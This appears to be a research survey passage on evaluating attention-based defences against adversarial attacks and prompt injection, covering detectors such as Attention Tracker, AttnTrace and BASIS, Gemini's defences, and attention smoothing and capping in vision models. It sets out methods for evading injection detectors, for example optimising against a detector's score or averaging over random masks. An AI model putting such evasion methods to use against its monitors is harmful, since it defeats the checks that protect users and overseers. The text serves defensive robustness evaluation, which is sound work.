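Attackers usually minimise a loss $L_{\text{attack}}(x)$ that gets smaller as the model comes closer to the error they want. Suppose a detector gives the input $x$ a suspicion score $s(x)$ and rejects it if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. An attacker who can compute that score can add it to the loss:

$$\min_x\; L_{\text{attack}}(x)+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;s(x)-t\bigr).$$

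The second term is zero once the input passes the detector, because looking even cleaner doesn't help the attacker. $\lambda$ sets the balance between changing the output and passing the detector. The network under attack computes the attention weights on the way to its output, so the attacker can use gradients to change both. For text, gradients can only guide a search among whole tokens, which is slower, but the attacker can combine the two goals in the same way.

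The detector holds up only if few inputs can change the model's output while keeping its attention weights normal. In the phrase "rather dull film", replacing "rather" raised that token's attention weight from 0.09 to 0.67 and the output from 1.7 to 4.4. A detector that monitors the weights would flag this change. But a replacement with a value of 36 instead of 6 would also raise the output to 4.4 if it kept the token's weight at 0.09 and left the other weights unchanged. Whether the attacker can find such a word depends on the model.

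### What counts as a fair test

Researchers first learned to distrust untested detectors in work on image classifiers. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner reported bypassing ten detection methods. It describes the same pattern in prompt injection, where several defences were published without any adaptive test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, draws the same lesson and cites Tramèr and colleagues (2020) among others.

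Jia and colleagues ask researchers to do their best to adapt known attacks to their own defence. They also want tests to cover many attacks, because an attacker needs only one that works. If two attacks each get past a detector on 30% of inputs, and those inputs don't overlap, an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60%. They want tests to vary the planted instruction too, since some earlier studies relied mainly on one that told the model to print a fixed word. For detectors, they want researchers to report false positive and false negative rates at a chosen threshold as well as AUC.

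Shi and colleagues add that a defense's results on one model may not hold on a newer one. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting, a technique that marks untrusted text in the prompt, kept the success rate of three automated attacks at or below 3%. On Gemini 2.0, one of the three succeeded 75% of the time. They also showed that attackers can adapt without access to a model's internals. Starting from an injection that worked on 4% of validation prompts, they made small random changes to its spelling and kept the best version at each step. After 100 steps, it worked on 32%.

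Failed attacks are harder to interpret, because a better search might have succeeded. Comparing an adaptive attack with the ordinary attack can reveal an inadequate search. An adaptive attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as well. If a reported adaptive attack does worse, the reported success rate understates the risk.

### ViTGuard's adaptive test

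Sun and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the masked autoencoder (MAE) and both ViTGuard detectors. They started from the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which they considered the strongest white-box attack, and added two terms to its loss:

$$J_{\text{CW}}(x,x_{\text{adv}})+\beta_{\text{attn}}\sum_{l=1}^{L}J_{\text{attn}}^{(l)}(x_{\text{adv}},x')+\beta_{\text{cls}}\sum_{l=1}^{L}J_{\text{cls}}^{(l)}(x_{\text{adv}},x').$$

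Here $x$ is the clean image, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image, and $x'$ is the MAE's reconstruction of $x_{\text{adv}}$. The added terms measure how much the attention and the CLS vectors of $x_{\text{adv}}$ and $x'$ differ in each of the $L$ layers.

Without the detector, this attack had a fooling rate of 55.8% on CIFAR-100 and 42.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. With ViTGuard at a false positive rate of 1%, the fooling rates fell to 24.3% and 11.6%. Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks failed to compromise their defence.

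The ordinary CW attack, included for comparison, fooled ViT-16 on almost every image, so its undetected errors are the share that the detector missed. The table's last column shows the adaptive attack's undetected errors divided by all its successes. All figures except the false positive rates are in percent.

| Dataset | False positive rate | Ordinary CW, undetected | Adaptive CW, undetected | Adaptive successes that escaped detection |
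|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 6.5 | 24.3 | 44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 0.2 | 6.7 | 12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 13.3 | 11.6 | 27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5% | 3.6 | 5.6 | 13 |

Far fewer of the adaptive images fooled the classifier, but those that did were more likely to escape detection. On CIFAR-100, undetected errors nearly quadrupled at the 1% setting. On Tiny-ImageNet they fell slightly, so the attacker would have done better to ignore the detector. Sun and colleagues don't state which classifier the adaptive attack targeted, however. If it was ViT-32, the ordinary attack's figure on Tiny-ImageNet is 10.3% instead of 13.3%, and the adaptive attack increased undetected errors by about one percentage point.

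This result more likely reflects a weak attack than a strong defence, at least on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack tried to match the attention and CLS vectors in all 12 layers, although ViTGuard compares only one. An attacker who knows the detector could match only that layer, which could make it easier to fool the classifier. Sun and colleagues also tuned $\beta_{\text{attn}}$ and $\beta_{\text{cls}}$ separately, each with the other set to zero, and then combined the two best values. Those values need not be the best pair, and an attacker could choose a different pair for each image. The ordinary attack ran for 30 steps, and an attack that must also match attention and CLS vectors probably needs more.

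The random masks raise a further difficulty. Because ViTGuard draws a new one for each check, an attacker cannot know which reconstruction the detector will use. Sun and colleagues argue that this randomness hinders the attacker's optimisation. But an attacker can draw $n$ random masks, reconstruct the image with each, and minimise the average distance:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_{\text{adv}},x'_i).$$

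An image that keeps this average low should pass under most masks, including ones the attacker never tried. The loss that Sun and colleagues describe uses only a single reconstruction. Averaging would be practical, since using 20 masks at each of 1,000 steps means running the MAE 20,000 times. That would take about 48 seconds at the 2.4 milliseconds per run that Sun and colleagues measured, plus the time for computing gradients.

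The transfer attack SGM did better on Tiny-ImageNet, even though its attacker knows much less. At the same 1% false positive rate, it fooled the classifier undetected on about 34% of correctly classified images with ViT-16 and 48% with ViT-32. The comparison isn't exact because SGM and CW limit the perturbation in different ways. But an attacker with full knowledge could also use SGM, so the 11.6% is a poor guide to what such an attacker could achieve. The adaptive test also leaves out patch attacks, which the attention detector had performed best against.

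### An independent test of Attention Tracker

Hung and colleagues introduced Attention Tracker without testing it against adaptive attacks, as Jia and colleagues point out. Jia's group later ran such tests on one model, Qwen2 1.5B. The group was independent of Hung's, but five of the six evaluators had also worked on DataSentinel, a competing detector.

They used two collections of tasks. The first, Open-Prompt-Injection, which Hung and colleagues had also used, provided 700 clean texts and 4,900 attacked ones. They built the second, MMLU-PI, by planting other questions in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The first attack was an ordinary one that joined several well-known, manually written phrases.

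On Open-Prompt-Injection, Attention Tracker had error rates of 0.00 with this attack. On MMLU-PI, its AUC was also 1.00 and it raised no false alarms, but it missed 69% of the injections. An AUC this high means some threshold would have separated clean from attacked texts nearly perfectly, but the one used was too low. For example, if clean texts have focus scores between 0.70 and 0.80 and attacked texts between 0.40 and 0.60, a threshold of 0.65 separates them without error. A threshold of 0.46 misses most of the attacks, even though the ranking of the texts is the same.

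Jia and colleagues then optimised injections to evade the detector while still making the model carry out the planted task. They let the attacker alter only the text leading into the injection at first, then also the planted instruction, and finally the data that came with it. The table shows the share of injections that Attention Tracker missed.

| Attack | Open-Prompt-Injection | MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|
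| Ordinary injection | 0% | 69% |
| Adaptive: lead-in text only | 66% | 100% |
| Adaptive: lead-in and instruction | 96% | 100% |
| Adaptive: lead-in, instruction and data | 96% | 100% |

Open-Prompt-Injection gives the clearer evidence because the detector had worked perfectly there before the attacker adapted, whereas on MMLU-PI the misplaced threshold had already let most attacks through. The optimised attacks took a lot of compute, so Jia and colleagues tried them on only 50 cases from Open-Prompt-Injection and 25 from MMLU-PI. The detector missed 33 of the 50, so its true miss rate on Open-Prompt-Injection could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 79%. It missed all 25 on MMLU-PI, where the true rate could still be as low as 86%. These ranges are wide, but even at their lower ends the detector misses more than half of the optimised attacks.

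Every injection that got past the detector also made the model give the attacker's answer. So an attack can apparently succeed without drawing enough attention away from the original instruction to trigger an alarm, at least in the few heads that Attention Tracker uses. Attention in other heads may still have shifted, and a detector that used those heads might have caught these injections, but it would also give the attacker a new score to minimise. Rennervate and AlignSentinel, for example, use attention from every head, but both reduce it to scores that an attacker with the detector's parameters can compute.

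The test covers one small model from 2024. Jia and colleagues also report only miss rates for the adaptive attacks, not AUC, so a better threshold might have caught some of the missed attacks.

### Google DeepMind's test

Shi and colleagues tested an attention tracker as part of Google DeepMind's work on protecting Gemini. They ran it on Gemma 2 9B, an open model that Hung and colleagues had also used, because running it on Gemini would have taken too much computing. The simulated attacker sent an email meant to make an assistant pass on private information. Two automated search methods produced the injections, and without a defence the best ones succeeded 96% and 76% of the time.

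At a threshold with a 10% false positive rate, the tracker caught 87% of the injections from the first method and 69% from the second. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms, but the tracker then had trouble detecting injections from the second method. The 10% is a worst case, since Shi and colleagues report the highest false positive rate for any single harmless email. ShieldGemma, a classifier that reads only the text, did better, with high detection rates and no false alarms.

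The searches optimised the injections against the model, and Shi and colleagues describe no search that took the tracker into account. The results are therefore a minimum for what an attacker who knows about the tracker could achieve. Such an attacker would get 31% of injections past the tracker at this threshold by using the second method unchanged, and more by adapting the method successfully.

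### Tracing an attack after it has succeeded

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use attention for a different task. Their method starts when someone has already noticed a bad output, such as a suspiciously favourable review of a scientific paper, and it looks for the passages that caused it. AttnTrace works in four steps:

1. Split the material that the model read into passages, and draw 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages.
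2. For each subset, record how much attention the tokens of the output give to each token of the passages.
3. Score each passage by the average of its five highest token weights.
4. Average each passage's scores over the subsets, and report the passages with the highest results.

Using only five tokens keeps unimportant words from diluting the score. The random subsets help when an attacker plants the same instruction in three passages, which then share the attention, so each looks less important than it is. When a subset contains one of the three, the chance that it contains neither of the others is about $0.6\times0.6=36\%$, and that passage can then receive the attention that all three would have shared. In one test with long texts, 99% of the passages that AttnTrace identified were malicious, compared with 77% for a plain average of attention weights.

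Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace against attackers with full access to the model. They added one malicious passage to the material for each question and optimised its beginning or end to produce the wrong answer while receiving little attention from the answer's tokens. To make the attack easier, they limited AttnTrace to attention from one layer, so the attacker had to control only that layer.

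The optimised passages produced the wrong answer in 94% to 98% of cases, and AttnTrace ranked the malicious passage first every time. When the attacker optimised only for low attention, the success rate dropped to between 28% and 62%, and AttnTrace still found the passage in every successful attack. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the optimisation could not push the malicious passage's attention much below three times the level typical of clean passages before the model stopped giving the wrong answer. They take this as evidence that a passage can hardly control the output without drawing attention.

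However, the attack minimised average attention over all tokens of the malicious passage, while AttnTrace scores only the five highest. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, of which five have a weight of 0.020 and the rest 0.001. Its average is 0.0029. If the attacker pushes the 45 small weights to zero, the average drops by almost a third, to 0.0020, but AttnTrace's score stays at 0.020. An attack that minimised the five highest weights, averaged over random subsets, would be a harder test.

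AttnTrace also has an easier task than a detector. It is used after something is known to have gone wrong and only has to rank the passages, so it needs no threshold and raises no false alarms in the usual sense. Attention Tracker has to classify every input before the model answers. It measures how much the last token of the prompt attends to the original instruction, which an injection can apparently leave almost unchanged. AttnTrace instead measures how much the finished answer attends to the passage that produced it, which may be harder to hide.

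Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that scatters parts of an instruction over four passages. When AttnTrace reported five passages, it found 77% to 87% of the malicious ones, depending on the dataset. When it reported ten, it found 88% to 98%, but more than half of the passages it named were harmless. Wang and colleagues did not optimise these attacks against AttnTrace, and they removed the user's instruction from the prompt because current models mostly resisted the attack otherwise.

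Tracing can also help a detector with long inputs. In a test on long texts, Attention Tracker missed 64% of the simplest injections and had a false positive rate of 13%. When it checked only the three most influential passages, as picked out by AttnTrace, it missed 21% and had a false positive rate of 6%. The attackers in this test knew about neither method. The combination comes too late to prevent a bad output, because AttnTrace needs a finished response and takes 10 to 20 seconds.

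### Must an attacker beat one test or both?

Qin and colleagues tested BASIS against adaptive attacks. Their standard attacker cannot see inside the model, but the adaptive attacker also receives both probes' scores. They report that BASIS maintained strong protection against injections that would otherwise have succeeded, across eight types of attack, including adaptive ones.

BASIS rejects an input only if both probes raise an alarm, so an informed attacker has to get past just one of them and can choose which. If optimised injections got past the existence probe 10% of the time and the breach probe 20% of the time, BASIS would let through between 20% and 30% of them, depending on how many got past both. ViTGuard's joint detector instead rejects an image if either of its two tests is positive. With the same error rates, it would let through at most 10% of attacks but raise more false alarms.

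One probe may be harder to evade than the other. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe relies on about ten heads per task and the breach probe on 100 to 300. To evade the breach probe, an attacker needs an injection that the model follows while its attention looks as it does when it resists one. The two probes use largely different heads, so an attacker may be able to evade one without changing attention in the heads the other uses.

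Good results on ordinary attacks are weak evidence that a detector will survive adaptive ones. Qin and colleagues trained existence probes on one type of non-adaptive attack at a time, and each probe detected all six types with an AUC of 1.000. Attention Tracker also had an average AUC of 1.000 on all six models in their main tests. It had the same AUC in the evaluation by Jia and colleagues before the adaptive attacks defeated it.

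The next table compares the tests. The results measure different things, so only the rows for the same method are roughly comparable.

| Method and model | What the attacker knew or used | Who ran the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTGuard, ViT classifiers | Classifier, MAE and both detectors | Its developers | 24.3% (CIFAR-100) and 11.6% (Tiny-ImageNet) fooled undetected at 1% false positives |
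| Attention Tracker, original study | No adaptive test | Its developers | Missing |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen2 1.5B | Model and detector | Jia and colleagues | 66–96% missed on Open-Prompt-Injection, 100% on MMLU-PI |
| Attention tracker, Gemma 2 9B | Feedback from the model, but not the tracker | Google DeepMind | 13% and 31% missed at 10% false positives; adaptive test missing |
| AttnTrace, Llama 3.1 8B | Model and its attention, but not the exact score | Its developers | Source found in every successful attack |
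| BASIS, open language models | Scores of both probes | Its developers | Developers report strong protection |

Outsiders targeted a detector's own score in only one test, and the detector failed. Developers have less reason to search hard for attacks that evade their own method, and ViTGuard's test shows how much the result can depend on the details of the attack. But the outsiders tested a different detector on a different kind of model, so their result doesn't show that ViTGuard or BASIS would fail in the same way.

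### Is the weakness peculiar to attention?

Defences that don't use attention have similar problems. Shi and colleagues tested eight of them on Gemini 2.0, first against injections optimised without regard to the defence and then against injections adapted to it. They used three automated search methods, and the table shows the percentage success rate of the most successful method in each case.

| Defence | Not adapted | Adapted |
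|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 67.6 | 98.4 |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Spotlighting | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Self-reflection (the model checks for an attack) | 44.2 | 66.2 |
| Warning in the prompt | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| User-instruction classifier | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Perplexity filter (flags improbable text) | 99.8 | 75.0 |
| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2 | 14.8 |

Adapting the attack raised the success rate for six of the eight defences. The other two results fail the check described earlier, because an attacker who knew about the perplexity filter could have used the injections that worked 99.8% of the time. The lower figures must therefore come from the search rather than the strength of the defence. The warning and the user-instruction classifier held up well against all three methods. However, success rates don't include false alarms, and on Gemini 1.5 Flash the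 retrieved-data classifier flagged 82.1% of harmless inputs.

The same holds for images, where the response-profile detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far also did worse once attackers took it into account.

The closest comparison with Attention Tracker comes from Jia and colleagues, who also ran adaptive attacks on StruQ and SecAlign, two versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. They used the same 50 and 25 cases as for Attention Tracker, but the protected model was larger and the attack had no detector to evade. The optimised injections succeeded every time against StruQ. Against SecAlign, they scored 0.46 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.88 on MMLU-PI, where 1 means that the model always completed the planted task. On these cases, Attention Tracker was about as easy to defeat as StruQ and easier than SecAlign. SecAlign's resistance came with a lower average score on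 the ordinary tasks in Open-Prompt-Injection, 0.48 compared with 0.65 for the original Llama 3.

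## Does smoothing attention make a transformer more robust?

Smoothing attention makes a transformer somewhat harder to fool with patches that draw its attention, but a hard limit on attention weights has worked better. Smoothing can also do harm, because a layer that spreads its attention evenly is worse at ignoring damaged parts of an input and at staying focused on the important ones. Sharpening attention may be a better defence against attacks that dilute it.

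### What a temperature does to attention weights

The simplest form of smoothing divides every attention score by a temperature $T$ before softmax:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}.$$

The ratio between two tokens' weights is then $e^{(s_i-s_j)/T}$. A higher temperature brings this ratio closer to 1, making the weights more equal. A temperature below 1 does the reverse, and near zero the highest-scoring token gets almost all the weight. The tokens keep the same ranking at every temperature. The standard layer's division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ works the same way, so smoothing adds a second divisor.

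Take an invented image with 196 patches, in which one patch has a score of 8 for some query and the other 195 have a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the high-scoring patch receives

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+195}=\frac{2981}{3176}\approx94\%$$

of the attention. At a temperature of 2, $e^8$ becomes $e^4\approx54.6$, and the share drops to 22%. The next table also shows what happens if the attacker doubles the score.

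| Score of the patch | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 22% | 4% |
| 16 | 100% | 94% | 22% |

An attacker who can raise the score from 8 to 16 therefore cancels a temperature of 2. In general, to cancel a temperature of $T$, the attacker needs a score gap $T$ times as large. How hard that is depends on how much a patch's pixels can change its key, which some attention layers limit with normalisation.

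The attacker can also increase a patch's value instead of its attention score. A patch's contribution to the output is its attention weight times its value, so a patch with 22% of the attention contributes as much as it did with 94% if its value is 4.3 times as large. Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary gradient attacks work mainly through the values, which a temperature doesn't change.

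Smoothing also takes attention away from useful patches. If the patch with a score of 8 contains the head of the bird that the model has to identify, it loses as much attention as an adversarial patch would in its place, because softmax receives only the scores. A trained model may be able to compensate, for example by collecting the same information over several heads or layers.

Smoothing can even help an attacker's search, because it makes the nearly flat regions of softmax steeper. If the attacker controls a patch with a score of 0 in the invented image, and the useful patch still has a score of 8, the attacker's patch has a weight of 0.0003 at a temperature of 1. That weight rises by about 0.0003 per unit of score. Raising the temperature to 2 makes this slope about six times as steep, so a gradient attack gets a clearer signal that attention is worth targeting. Lowering the temperature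 from 1 to 0.5 makes the slope about 1,400 times flatter. A sharpened model can therefore resist gradient attacks simply because it hides the useful gradients. This effect, called gradient masking, makes a model look robust even though adversarial examples still exist.

### Gu and colleagues' test on image classifiers

Gu and colleagues proposed temperature smoothing to address the weakness they had found in vision transformers. They report that it made ViT more robust to adversarial patches at several temperatures and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean images. DeiT and LeViT also became clearly more robust, while Swin, whose local windows already limit a patch's reach, improved only slightly.

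Gu and colleagues don't say whether the attacker recomputed the patches for the smoothed model. This matters because adversarial patches this small rarely work on a model they weren't made for. In the same study, 16-by-16-pixel patches made for one of the four main models fooled another at most 2.2% of the time, even between two sizes of DeiT. If they reused patches made for the original model, some of the improvement would come from the mismatch between the two models, and recomputing the patches could undo it.

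A new search would also take little computation. Successful attacks on DeiT-tiny needed an average of 65 steps, and the attackers were allowed 10,000. A defence that only made attacks take ten times as many steps would have little effect on the final fooling rate.

### Does smoothing always keep the output closer to the clean one?

Gu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for smoothing. Let $\alpha^*_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ in the clean image, $\alpha_{ij}$ the weight under attack, and $x_j$ the vector of token $j$. They measure the deviation caused by the attack as

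$$d=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}x_j-\sum_j\alpha^*_{ij}x_j,$$

and state that replacing $\alpha_{ij}$ with the smoothed weights makes it smaller. They offer no proof, and the claim is false in general. If an attack leaves the attention weights unchanged, the original layer's deviation is zero. The smoothed layer still gives different weights from the original one, so its deviation is usually above zero.

The next table shows the size of the problem for the 196-patch image. In the first two rows, one useful patch has a score of 8 and a value of 1, and all other patches have a value of 0. In the last row, the clean image has no useful patch, all scores are 0, and only the attacker's patch has a nonzero value.

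| Invented attack | Clean output, $T=1$ | Attacked output, $T=1$ | Attacked output, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in attention | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Attacker's patch scores 12 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attacker's patch scores 8 and has a value of 10 | 0.05 | 9.39 | 2.19 |

In the last case, where the clean attention was even and the attacker concentrated it, smoothing reduces the deviation from 9.34 to 2.14. In the middle case it hardly helps, because most of the attention it takes from the attacker's patch goes to the background instead of the useful patch. In the first case, smoothing causes all the damage.

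Smoothing can still work when the inequality doesn't hold. A network may work well enough with the smoothed layer's lower output of 0.22 on clean images, in which case the relevant comparison is between that layer's clean and attacked outputs. In the middle row, the attack would reduce the smoothed output from 0.22 to 0.08, a loss of 62%, while the original layer's output falls by 98%. The effect on the whole network therefore has to be measured in experiments.

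### A second test, on models that label every pixel

*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares temperature smoothing with its own design, the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM), which limits the largest attention weights and drops others at random. The experiment uses semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. A patch in one corner can corrupt the labels across the whole image.

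One of their tests used street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The attacker filled a 100 by 100 pixel square in the bottom right corner and tried to cause as many errors as possible. The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU) in percent. For each class, the intersection over union is the area where the prediction and the correct labels overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. The mIoU is the average over the classes.

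| Model | No defence: clean | Attacked | Temperature: clean | Attacked | RAM: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal (convolutional, with global attention) | 76.1 | 25.5 | 75.4 | 27.5 | 75.9 | 35.6 |
| SegFormer | 78.6 | 23.6 | 77.9 | 24.9 | 78.0 | 32.7 |
| SeMask (Swin) | 79.1 | 37.8 | 77.2 | 39.9 | 78.1 | 51.0 |
| UPerNet (Swin) | 78.9 | 35.6 | 77.4 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 48.3 |

Smoothing recovered between 1.3 and 3.6 points under attack but lowered scores on clean images by between 0.6 and 1.9 points. If attacks are rare, the loss outweighs the gain. RAM recovered 9 to 13 points with a smaller drop on clean images, although every model under attack remained far below its clean score.

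Yuan and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong labels in advance. In their Permute attack, the attacker tries to make the model replace every class in the image with one that does not appear in it. They measured success by the mIoU between the model's output and the attacker's labels, so a lower score is better for the defender. On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes, smoothing reduced this score on all five models they report. The smallest reduction was from 79.2% to 75.1%, on a DeiT-based model, and the largest was from 70.4% to 57.0%, on Segmenter, which uses a plain ViT. However, smoothing also lowered Segmenter's mIoU on clean images by 4.8 points.

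A defence can make the output match the attacker's chosen labels less often without making more of the labels correct. With RAM, the match on Nonlocal fell from 40.4% to 14.6%, but only 25.6% of the pixels outside the patch had the correct label, compared with 80.3% on clean images. On SegFormer, smoothing reduced the share of correct pixels under attack from 7.6% to 3.2%.

### Capping the largest weight

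RAM's main component puts a ceiling on how much attention any token can receive. Each score $A$ first passes through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. With $N$ tokens and a chosen cap $c$, the new score is

$$A'=\frac12\left(\frac{A}{1+|A|}+1\right)\log\left((N-1)\frac{c}{1-c}\right).$$

The fraction $A/(1+|A|)$ always lies between −1 and 1, so $A'$ lies between 0 and the logarithm. A token gets the largest possible weight when its own new score is at the top of this range and all the others are at 0. Its share is then

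$$\frac{(N-1)\frac{c}{1-c}}{(N-1)\frac{c}{1-c}+(N-1)}=c.$$

Yuan and colleagues tried several caps between 0.2 and 0.6 and chose 0.3. With that cap, the logarithm is about 4.43 for the 196-patch image. The patch with a score of 8 gets a new score of 4.18, and the patches with a score of 0 get 2.21. The high-scoring patch then has a weight of 3.5%, close to what a temperature of 4 would give. If the attacker doubles its score to 16, its weight rises only to 4.0%, and it can't exceed 4.5% while the other scores stay at 0, however high the score. With a temperature of 4, doubling the score would have raised the weight to 22%.

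The cap applies to each token separately, but an adversarial patch can cover many tokens. If an attacker controlled ten of the 196 tokens and gave them all extremely high scores, those ten would together receive about a third of the attention. The cap also doesn't limit the value vectors. And it restricts useful tokens as much as adversarial ones, which may explain the small losses on clean images.

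RAM's second component sets half of the attention weights to zero at random. Ordinary dropout does this only during training, but RAM also does it at inference, so that an adversarial patch sometimes has no influence. This is unlikely for a large patch, because a query's weight on one adversarial token is zeroed half the time, but its weights on ten are all zeroed only about once in 1,000 tries. An ablation on SegFormer, with the Permute attack on ADE20K, separates the effects of the two components.

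| Components in use | Clean mIoU | Match with attacker's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| Random dropout | 48.4 | 46.8 |
| Cap | 48.1 | 34.1 |
| Both | 48.3 | 33.7 |

Almost all the benefit comes from the cap, but most of it disappeared when Yuan and colleagues applied the dropout before the cap. In that order, predictions matched the attacker's labels 45.6% of the time.

### Did the attackers adapt to the cap?

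Yuan and colleagues attacked RAM with ten methods, including two adaptive attacks that they designed by extending DAG, an ordinary attack. One adds a term that increases the variance of the attention weights, and the other directly increases attention to the patch. The table gives the match with the attacker's labels, in percent, for three models protected by RAM.

| Attack | SegFormer | UPerNet (DeiT) | SeMask (Swin) |
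|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 33.7 | 51.7 | 18.3 |
| DAG, more variance in attention | 30.8 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| DAG, more attention to the patch | 31.2 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Attack averaged over random changes | 31.3 | 49.4 | 13.0 |
| AutoAttack | 39.1 | 60.4 | 21.1 |

The adaptive attacks mostly did worse than the attack they were built on, so these results provide little evidence of how well RAM resists a competent adaptive attacker. They seem to have failed because both try to raise attention weights, which the cap prevents. A better adaptive attack would slightly raise the scores of many tokens, or leave attention alone and target the values.

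The squeezing function may also hide gradients. Its slope at a score of 8 is 1/81 of its slope at 0, so an attacker who follows gradients gets a weak signal wherever scores are large. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, partly checks for this because one of the four uses random search instead of gradients. It was the strongest attack in the table on all three models, but RAM still reduced its success rate from 58.4% to 39.1% on SegFormer and from 84.5% to 60.4% on the DeiT-based model. The improvement is therefore probably real, but smaller than the adaptive tests suggest.

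Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, is the usual alternative. On Cityscapes, a version designed for segmentation did about as well as RAM under attack and took about three times as long to train. Combining the two added 0.8 to 2.7 points to RAM's results, so the cap and adversarial training seem to overlap a good deal in what they protect against.

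### Random masking when training text models

Another way to stop a model from relying on a few attention weights is to remove some weights at random during training. *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with S-Attend, which masks a random 10%, 20% or 50% of the attention weights in every head at each training step. The model has to learn to answer correctly from the rest. This penalises a model that needs one specific connection between two words, but unlike a temperature, it doesn't make any particular row of an attention map more even.

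The S-Attend experiments used BERT-Base on two multiple-choice tasks, ReClor (logical reasoning) and DREAM (understanding dialogues). The attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace words with similar ones. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training for text models. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best masking rate for each task (50% for ReClor and 20% for DREAM).

| Training | ReClor: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DREAM: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
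|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 19.3 | 3.8 |
| FreeLB | 50.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| S-Attend | 52.8 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 |

On ReClor, the attacks reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero but reduced the S-Attend model's by less than two points. The S-Attend result is suspiciously good. Liong and colleagues describe the attacked data as test sets augmented by each attack, and they don't make clear whether the attackers searched for new word changes against each defended model. If they reused texts built to fool the ordinary model, that model would score near zero and almost any other model would do far better.

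The other results fit this explanation. Every defended model lost little accuracy under attack on ReClor. One model trained on examples from TextFooler scored 47.8% on clean data, 47.4% under TextFooler and 47.8% under BERT-Attack, which it had not seen in training. Adversarial searches run against each model separately would normally do more damage. The comparison between S-Attend and FreeLB may still be fair, since both faced the same test, but it doesn't show how well either would withstand an attacker with access to the model.

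In a harder test in the same paper, the model with S-Attend still failed on most questions. The test used HackAttend, a diagnostic method that leaves the words unchanged and masks attention connections inside the model. It ranks layers, heads and individual connections by their importance to the answer, then masks the most important connections until the answer becomes wrong. When it could mask 1% of the connections in the heads it chose, it succeeded on 98.9% of DREAM questions with the ordinary model and 97.5% with S-Attend. At 0.1%, the rates were 91.2% and 85.1% on DREAM, and 99.6% and 87.1% on ReClor.

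An outside attacker couldn't delete connections this way, so these rates don't measure a practical risk. But they do show that random masking gives limited protection. A model trained on ReClor with half of its connections randomly removed still failed on every question when HackAttend removed the right 1%.

### Natural corruption is a different problem

A model that is robust to noise, blur and bad weather isn't necessarily robust to attacks, which target its weaknesses. Smoothing may even make a transformer more robust to attacks but less robust to ordinary image damage, because a higher temperature weakens its ability to give corrupted patches little attention.

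Suppose that noise has damaged 96 of the 196 patches in the invented image, and that the model has learned to give damaged patches a score of −4 and the 100 intact patches a score of 0. The damaged patches together receive 2% of the attention at a temperature of 1, 11% at a temperature of 2, and 26% at a temperature of 4. Raising the temperature therefore increases attention to the damaged patches, even though it reduced attention to the single adversarial patch. Gu and colleagues report smoothing results only for adversarial patches, so their results don't show whether smoothing has this drawback in practice.

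Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, changed attention specifically to resist natural corruption. They noticed that in trained models, almost all tokens attend to the same few tokens. When they added noise to an image, the tokens often attended to a completely different few. They proposed two remedies.

The first, token-aware pooling, mixes each token with its neighbours before the attention step. The model computes several versions of each token, one unchanged and the others averaged over increasingly wide neighbourhoods, and a small network sets the weight of each. Tokens next to an important one then also carry useful information, so the model depends less on a single position.

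The second is an additional training loss that makes the rows of the attention map differ from each other. Let $\hat A_i$ be row $i$ of the map after setting all weights below $2/N$ to zero, and $\bar A$ the average of these rows. The loss for a layer is the average cosine similarity between each row and that average:

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat A_i\cdot\bar A}{\lVert\hat A_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar A\rVert}.$$

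This diversity loss measures how similar the attention rows are to each other, not how smooth each row is. If all 196 tokens spread their attention evenly over the same 49 patches, each row is fairly smooth, but the rows are identical, so the loss is 1, the worst possible value. If every token attends only to itself, each row is as concentrated as possible, and the loss is only $1/\sqrt{196}\approx0.07$. Models trained with the loss moved toward this second pattern. Their attention maps developed a strong diagonal, where each token keeps most of its attention on itself, and pooling widened the diagonal to include nearby tokens.

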